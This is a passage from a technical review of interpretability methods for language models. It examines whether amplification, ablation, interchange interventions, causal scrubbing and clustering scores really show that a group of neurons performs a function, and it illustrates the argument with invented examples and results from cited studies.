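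Deng and colleagues measured how ablation affected other tasks, but not how amplification did. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs, while ablating the verb components lowered it to 73% on countries and 64% on translation.

### Doubling the neurons behind an answer

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for the neurons behind individual multiple-choice answers in Llama-2-7B. For each question, they scored neurons by attribution and lowered the scores of neurons that also scored highly on many other questions. They then removed neurons common to more than 30% of the questions, which left an average cluster of about 13 to 15 neurons per question.

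They doubled or zeroed each cluster and measured the change in the probability of the right answer, both on the question used to find the cluster and on questions from unrelated subjects or languages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons.

| Measure | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related change ÷ unrelated change, cluster | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
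| Same ratio, random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Answers flipped, cluster | 12.6% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 24.8% |
| Answers flipped, random neurons | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The clusters clearly had more influence than random neurons, but even where the ratio was 41.2, only 16.6% of answers flipped. The test is also circular, because Chen and colleagues chose each cluster for its influence on the same question. Testing each cluster on new questions about the same fact would show whether it carries knowledge of that fact or only affects one prompt.

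The attribution score adds up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its natural value. It therefore estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron, but not the effect of raising its activation above the natural value. A neuron that helps at its natural activation might do harm when that activation is doubled.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) found cases like this in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, when they adapted Chen and colleagues' method to whole tasks. In Baichuan 2-7B, doubling the selected neurons lowered performance on commonsense questions and on dividing sentences into phrases.

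Li and colleagues' own method looks for both "good" neurons, which support a task, and "bad" ones, which inhibit it. They changed 100 neurons in each intervention on LLaMA 2-7B. Across four tasks, accuracy rose by 14.3% of its original value when they doubled good neurons, 10.8% when they zeroed bad ones, and 16.7% when they did both. They reported the best of the different mixes of good and bad neurons they tried, which almost guaranteed some advantage for the combination. The separate results are better evidence that the two kinds need opposite treatment. Strengthening one task's neurons sometimes improved other tasks too, so a gain on the intended task doesn't show that the effect is specific to that task.

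### Language-specific neurons

In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that are active mainly on text in one or a few languages. They tested 18 languages and compared several interventions by how often each raised the probability of an answer in the target language relative to the same answer in the original language. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Indonesian sentences.

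| Target language | Neurons fixed at a high value recorded on target-language text | Neurons raised by their own maximum in the current sentence | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.5% | 96.2% | 84.3% |
| French | 100% | 95.1% | 84.9% |
| Tamil | 100% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Malay | 47.6% | 31.9% | 37.8% |

The Tamil results probably illustrate the zero-activation problem. Tamil-specific neurons may barely activate anywhere in an Indonesian sentence, so even their maximum activation in that sentence has little effect. The score counts "no change" as a failure, so it doesn't distinguish an intervention that did nothing from one that moved the model the wrong way. The failure with Malay may come from its similarity to Indonesian, as Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest.

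Zeroing the English neurons usually shifted the model towards English, the same direction as amplifying them, possibly because their activations are slightly below zero on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them. Fixing them at their 10th percentile, a lower value, shifted the model towards English only 33.5% of the time.

Even a score of 100% doesn't mean that the model would write in the target language, because a tiny shift in probability counts as much as a large one. Amplifying neurons can also influence which language the model favours without making it much better at using that language. Across six models, strengthening a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.76 and +1.27 percentage points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Strengthening another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

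### Dormant pathways

Strongly amplifying a cluster can produce a behaviour by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use, as it did with the dormant cluster in the invented example. Amplification is even more prone than ablation to off-distribution activations, because it deliberately pushes activations beyond their natural values. The model's response may show only how later layers handle an unusual signal, rather than how the model normally behaves.

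Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a related problem can arise even without an especially strong push. They replaced the part of a layer's activity that lies along a chosen direction with its value from another input. This may change the output as if it had altered the intended feature, when it has actually activated a dormant parallel pathway.

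An invented example with two units shows how. Unit a tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, but no later layer uses it. Unit b is zero on every ordinary sentence, but would make the model write "are" if it became active. The model normally uses other neurons to choose the verb. On a singular sentence, the researcher changes a and b by equal amounts until their sum matches its value on a plural sentence.

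| State | Unit a | Unit b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Singular sentence after the intervention | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The intervention activates b, so the model writes "are". This result could mislead the researcher into thinking they have found where the model stores the number of the subject, even though a has no influence and b normally carries no information. Copying the complete values of both units from the plural sentence would leave b at zero and the output unchanged. Replacing whole neurons with natural values therefore avoids this particular mistake, but amplifying a cluster that contains b does not, nor does strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature that spreads over both units.

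In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. The test can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. Wu, Geiger and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

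The objection to the definition is reasonable. A direction found by comparing singular and plural sentences will often include some activity that doesn't affect later layers, and this alone doesn't make the explanation wrong. But the reply doesn't show that a successful push is enough evidence of a cluster's normal role. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such interventions, but ask what further evidence would show that one is faithful to the model.

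Ablation on ordinary inputs can provide some of that evidence, since removing a dormant cluster should change nothing. Removing an active cluster may also change nothing if other neurons compensate, so the researcher should also ablate likely substitutes. The researcher can then check whether the cluster becomes active on ordinary inputs that call for the behaviour, and whether amplifying it within its natural range is enough to produce the behaviour.

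Deng and colleagues' country components do well by these standards. Ablating the China component made the model name other capitals, most often Madrid, and the strength that worked best for changing the country was only a tenth of the recorded maximum. The −50 weights in Soligo and colleagues' saturation test are much harder to relate to normal behaviour. Their negation test is easier to relate to it, because it preserves the size of every weight.

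## Does passing the tests show that a cluster has a function?

A researcher who concludes from the tests in the previous sections that a cluster has a function is relying on four premises:

1. Altering the cluster changes a behaviour more than altering matched controls does.
2. The change is selective, so other behaviours stay mostly intact.
3. The best explanation of such a change is that the cluster performs a sub-task of the behaviour.
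4. The cluster's boundary is right, so its members belong together and no important neuron is missing.

Experiments can test premises 1 and 2 directly. Premise 3 is a claim about what the experimental results mean, and it can be false even when those results are reliable. Researchers rarely test premise 4.

### Selective compared with what?

Good matched controls and new data can make premise 1 very secure. Premise 2 also depends on which tasks the researcher tries. Suppose that 30% of all possible tasks need a certain component. If a researcher picks three tasks at random, the chance that exactly one of them needs the component is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44%. The component would then look specific to that task. With ten tasks the chance falls to 12%, and with 20 it is below 1%. Adding near-duplicate tasks doesn't help much, because they tend to need the same components.

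Jonas and Kording (2017) deliberately set up a case of this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers whose workings engineers fully understand. They removed one of its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) at a time and checked whether the machine could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one. If they tested every transistor, there were 385 whose removal stopped one or two games.

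Premise 3 implies that a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, and aren't specific to any game. They expect that the pattern wouldn't hold for other games.

A single transistor may be too small a part to have a recognisable job. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical case of damage on a larger scale. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the few with a specific video problem all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that video output needs the card, and the card does exist to produce video, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Jonas and Kording similarly accept that removing a whole graphics chip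 might reveal a rough division of labour, but deny that this amounts to understanding.

Premise 3 is therefore more reliable when the removed part is a real module. But whether the neurons form a real module is part of what the researcher is trying to find out, so premise 3 depends on premise 4.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single operation as a partial remedy, for instance by making the processor repeat the same calculation at every step. For a language model, the equivalent would be testing narrow operations instead of broad tasks. If a cluster carries digits in addition, ablating it should make the model worse at 27 + 15, which requires a carry, but not at 22 + 15. The same should hold when the sums are written in words. A cluster that helps with addition in general wouldn't produce this pattern.

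### What an ablation leaves open

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a more formal reason to doubt premise 3. It sets out a theory of when a simple model accurately describes a more complicated causal system, such as a neural network. The model is accurate if changing one of its variables has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

For an ablation, the simple model needs only three variables: the input, the output and a switch Z, which is 1 if the researcher has ablated the cluster and 0 otherwise. The rule for the output is:

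output = the degraded behaviour, if Z = 1 and the input is of the affected kind

output = the intact network's output, in all other cases

No variable in this model represents the information the cluster carries. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can help determine whether a network uses a concept, but not how. The same limit applies to sufficiency tests, where the switch indicates whether the researcher has ablated everything outside the chosen part.

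Passing the tests doesn't settle what a cluster does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and ablating a cluster makes its answers wrong. The cluster might carry the first number, the sum of the first two, the final answer or just a constant level of activity that later layers need. To tell these apart, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but gives the cluster the activations it had on 4 + 5 + 6.

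| What the cluster carries | Effect of ablation | Answer to 1 + 2 + 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | Wrong answers | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | Wrong answers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The final answer | Wrong answers | 15 |
| A constant level of activity | Wrong answers | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as counterfactual ablation, but the researcher predicts a particular new answer instead of a drop in accuracy. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the predicted answer. A high value is much stronger evidence for premise 3 than a selective drop in accuracy, because damage to a general-purpose part would hardly ever produce exactly 12.

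The swaps must be ones for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. If the second number were always 2, copying the cluster's activations from 4 + 2 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3 would produce 9 whether the cluster carried the first number or the sum of the first two.

#### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a whole circuit. Its central idea is that if a part carries only certain information, replacing its activations with others that carry the same information should change nothing. The researcher states which connections belong to the circuit and what each part of it represents. For every test input, the procedure then does two things throughout the network:

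- It replaces what flows through connections outside the circuit with values from randomly chosen inputs.
- It replaces what flows through connections inside the circuit with values from other inputs that agree with the test input on whatever the receiving part supposedly represents.

If the cluster in the example carries the sum of the first two numbers, then replacing its activations on 1 + 2 + 3 with those from 2 + 1 + 9 should leave the answer at 6, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. If it carries only the first number, the answer will change to 7. The final score is the proportion of the network's performance that remains after such replacements.

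Scrubbing is a more demanding test than ordinary ablation of everything outside the circuit, because the researcher has to specify what the circuit's parts represent. But Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the simple model only to select the replacement inputs. The researcher never changes a variable in that model to check whether the network changes to match. In their theory, scrubbing therefore has the same three-variable form as a sufficiency test. Unlike scrubbing, an interchange intervention includes a prediction about what happens when the information is different.

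Neither ablation nor amplification shows exactly which neurons belong to the cluster. Adding a neuron that affects nothing wouldn't change the result of either test.

### A test that replaces the cluster with a formula

Jonas and Kording mention a still higher standard, which is to describe a part accurately enough to replace it with an artificial component. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, came close to meeting it for a simple task. They trained networks to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by a fixed number n. If n is 91, for example, 60 + 40 gives 9.

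Most neurons in these networks respond to each number like a wave. As the number rises from 0 to n, the neuron's input signal goes up and down a fixed number of times, which is the neuron's frequency, f. Neurons that share a frequency form a cluster. In the simplest version of the theory, each cluster adds the following to the score of every possible answer k:

cos(2πf(k − a − b) / n)

This value is highest, at 1, when k is correct, but it can also be close to 1 for some wrong answers. Clusters with different frequencies give high values to different wrong answers, so their total is clearly highest for the right one.

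McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' signals with wave formulas fitted to them. In networks of up to four layers without attention, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the type of network used in current language models, the simplest formula worked well only for the first layer, and later layers needed extra terms.

This strongly supports premise 3, because the network keeps working when the proposed calculation replaces the neurons. However, a flexible enough formula could copy a neuron's responses without explaining them, particularly in later layers, where each fit combines waves of several frequencies. Fitting the formulas on some pairs of numbers and testing the altered network only on other pairs would help rule this out.

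### A cluster with a role but little effect on accuracy

In the same study, a necessity test misses a cluster with an identified role. In a network with n = 91, McCracken and colleagues found clusters with main frequencies of 35, 25, 8 and 42. The frequency-42 cluster has only four neurons. They call these "fine-tuning" neurons because each combines several waves, all with frequencies that are multiples of 7. Removing all four barely changed the network's accuracy.

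A possible reason is that the clusters at 35 and 42 partly duplicate each other. Since 91 is 7 × 13, a wave whose frequency is a multiple of 7 gives the same score to any two answers that differ by 13, so the scores from these two clusters depend only on the answer's remainder on division by 13. The following table applies the formula above to an idealised network in which the four clusters contribute equally.

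| Clusters kept | Score of the right answer | Score of the best wrong answer | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 2.98 | 1.02 | 100% |
| All except 42 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.59 | 100% |
| All except 35 | 3 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Only 35 and 42 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14% |

Removing the cluster at 42 reduces the margin by over 40% without causing any errors. In the last row, seven answers tie for first, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Measuring the loss or a logit difference would reveal the contribution of the cluster at 42. The real cluster probably contributes less than an equal share because it is so small.

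The evidence comes from a single training run, although about a quarter of McCracken and colleagues' runs contained fine-tuning neurons. Their account of this network is also inconsistent. They list four clusters, numbered 0 to 3, but elsewhere refer to two fine-tuning clusters numbered 3 and 4. A sceptic could also reply that they identified the neurons' role mainly from how the neurons respond to inputs, and that a neuron can respond in a regular way without having a function.

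### Where does a cluster end?

The small digit networks of Lange and colleagues cast the most doubt on premise 4, because grouping neurons by their responses to inputs gave different clusters from grouping them by their effects on the output. They also clustered 500 untrained networks and found the same mismatch, which training reduced only slightly. Much of the agreement among the effect-based measures was present before training too, so even consistent clusters don't necessarily reflect something the network has learned.

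An invented example shows why the mismatch matters for causal tests. A network answers questions in French and English. In each language, half the questions have a number as the answer and half have a name. Each of four neurons handles one combination of language and answer type.

| Neuron | Active on | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | French questions | Numbers |
| 2 | French questions | Names |
| 3 | English questions | Numbers |
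| 4 | English questions | Names |

Clustering by responses groups neurons 1 and 2 as a French cluster and neurons 3 and 4 as an English cluster. Ablating either cluster ruins its language and spares the other, which is a perfect double dissociation. Clustering by effects groups neurons 1 and 3 as a number cluster and neurons 2 and 4 as a name cluster. These clusters also show a perfect double dissociation, so both groupings pass even though they are incompatible.

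#### Adding, dropping and swapping members

A researcher can test a boundary by changing it slightly. Dropping a member should weaken the effect on the target task, adding an outsider shouldn't strengthen it much, and swapping a member for a similar outsider should make the cluster less effective or less selective. In the invented network, the French cluster passes all of these tests:

| Neurons ablated | French questions lost | English questions lost |
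|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the French cluster) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (neuron 2 dropped) | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 2 and 3 (neuron 3 added) | 100% | 50% |
| 1 and 4 (neuron 2 swapped for 4) | 50% | 50% |

The number cluster would pass the same tests if the target were questions with number answers. Boundary tests can therefore show that a boundary is right for a stated task, but not that it is the only correct way to divide the network.

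Testing every possible change is impractical in a large model. Swapping each of the six neurons in the "an" cluster for every other neuron in its layer would take 86,010 runs per prompt. The researcher could instead try the few neurons outside the cluster with the highest attribution scores in each layer, which are most likely to reveal a mistake. Shilov and colleagues' shuffled baseline is a swap test for a whole clustering, but it doesn't show whether any one cluster has the right members.

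Redundancy makes the drop test harder to interpret. In Shilov and colleagues' subset test, the "an" neurons in layers 5 and 14 worked almost as well on their own as all six did. The other four could also produce much of the same effect on their own, which is a good reason to keep them in the cluster even though dropping them makes little difference.

#### How many clusters?

The right boundary also depends on how finely one divides the network. Yu and colleagues sorted neurons into 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules, with these results for their largest model:

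| Number of modules | Average activation inside modules | Balance of module sizes | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 145.2 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 0.702 | 35.9 | 75.4% |
| 15 | 0.870 | 15.9 | 82.4% |
| 20 | 1.008 | 8.9 | 81.8% |

Their objective multiplies the first two measures. It can't determine the best number of modules, because the balance score falls automatically as modules become smaller. With perfectly equal modules, the balance score would fall by a factor of 16 between 5 and 20 modules, and the observed drop was almost exactly that. The average activation favours 20 modules and this classifier slightly favours 15.

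Yu and colleagues found that a programming module at the coarser setting split into narrower ones at the finer setting, including one for analysing and debugging code. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. They may be right, but an algorithm that has to return more groups will split some of them whether or not such a hierarchy exists. If the hierarchy is real, ablating the debugging module should harm debugging more than writing new programs, and ablating another programming module should do the reverse.

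#### When neurons are the wrong units

Sometimes no set of neurons carries one signal alone. Suppose one neuron's activation is the number signal plus the tense signal, and another's is the number signal minus the tense signal. Adding the two activations cancels out tense and leaves twice the number signal, so the network does store number separately from tense. But ablating either neuron damages both signals, and ablating both destroys them. Every cluster therefore fails the selectivity test, although the sum of the two activations would pass.

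Geiger and colleagues consider individual neurons insufficient as units of analysis for this reason. They allow researchers to re-describe a network as any set of separable parts if the re-description is reversible, and they treat the usefulness of each description as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. A selectivity test may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong units, even if the network has specialised parts.

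### More than one correct explanation

Research on modular addition shows that a well-supported explanation may not be the only one. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks trained on this task place numbers on a circle and add the angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Ablations supported this explanation. Zhong and colleagues then found that some networks instead average the two positions on the circle, a method they called the "pizza". Which method a network learned depended on its training, and both could occur in the same network.

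McCracken and colleagues found that neurons from clock and pizza networks looked alike when they adjusted for frequency. They argue that both networks use versions of a single, more abstract method. Each cluster narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set.

Ablating a frequency cluster can't distinguish these explanations, because the network would lose information about the answer under all three. Some of them can also be true together, since a network that adds angles can be described more abstractly as combining sets of candidates. A claim about a cluster's function therefore has to specify a level of detail, and each level needs its own test. To tell the clock from the pizza, one has to examine how the network combines the two numbers, whereas the abstract explanation only requires the right pattern of candidates.

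### Scores that involve no intervention

Many clustering studies judge their clusters without altering the network at all. One common measure is the modularity score mentioned earlier, which has this general form:

Q = share of all similarity that lies inside clusters − share expected by chance

Another is the silhouette score, which each neuron receives separately:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

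Here a is the neuron's average distance from the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score suggests that the neuron belongs in another cluster.

Both scores depend entirely on what counts as similar. In the invented question-answering network, suppose that two neurons have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0 if they match, and a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1 if they don't. The division into French and English clusters then receives these scores:

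| Score | Similarity based on responses | Similarity based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Graph modularity | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average silhouette | 1 | −0.5 |

The same clusters score very well under one definition and worse than chance under the other. Most studies that report such scores use only one definition, often one based on responses because responses are easy to record.

A third kind of evidence is semantic coherence, meaning that the inputs that activate a cluster have something in common. In Yu and colleagues' five-module example, a language model's summaries of such inputs included "Short, Direct Queries" and non-English content. These summaries describe kinds of input, not operations that the model under study performs on them.

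Yu and colleagues ran no ablations or amplifications, so they have no causal evidence that their modules perform the functions attributed to them. They reason that a highly active neuron significantly affects how the model processes a text. But they rescale each neuron's activation relative to its own average and spread, so a neuron with tiny outgoing weights can score as highly as a very influential one.

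Yu and colleagues' classifier results don't give much support to the exact grouping either. With 15 modules in the largest model, K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, scored only about a seventh as high as their method on the objective. Yet classifiers based on the K-means modules were 79.1% accurate, compared with 82.4% for those based on their own modules. They tested five other clustering algorithms but not random groups of neurons, so it isn't clear how much of this accuracy depends on having meaningful clusters.

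Such scores are still useful for comparing many clusterings with little compute before running causal tests, but they are poor substitutes for those tests, as the weak results of Shilov and colleagues' activation-based clusters showed.

### Trying the tests on networks with a known structure

Jonas and Kording argue that researchers should check their methods on systems they already understand before relying on them elsewhere. Besides removing transistors, they discuss an earlier attempt to sort some of the same chip's transistors into types by their wiring. Some of the groups made sense, such as one for transistors that store information and another for those that control the arithmetic unit. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which reverse a signal. Inverters all perform the same basic operation, but they don't share a role in the larger calculation because a chip can use them in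 many different circuits. Neurons clustered by similar wiring could also share an operation without sharing a role.

For neural networks, the equivalent is to plant a structure and see whether the tests recover it. The hand-built transformer that Miller and colleagues used to compare kinds of ablation is a small example. A fuller trial of the argument in this section would plant several kinds of part in one network:

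- a cluster that performs a sub-task of one behaviour
- a general-purpose cluster that only one of the test tasks happens to need, like the adding circuits in the microprocessor
- two clusters that can replace each other
- a pair of neurons that each mix the same two signals

A second researcher who does not know the design would then cluster the neurons, run the causal tests and name each cluster's function. The errors would show how often a cluster passes without having the function its name implies, and how often a real sub-task goes undetected.

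A test that works on planted networks might still fail on trained ones. Jonas and Kording note that their processor has a clearer organisation and far fewer modules than a brain, and lacks a brain's redundancy. A hand-built network would probably also be tidier than a trained one. Failures are easier to interpret, because a test that misidentifies parts in a simple network with a known design is unlikely to do better in a large language model.
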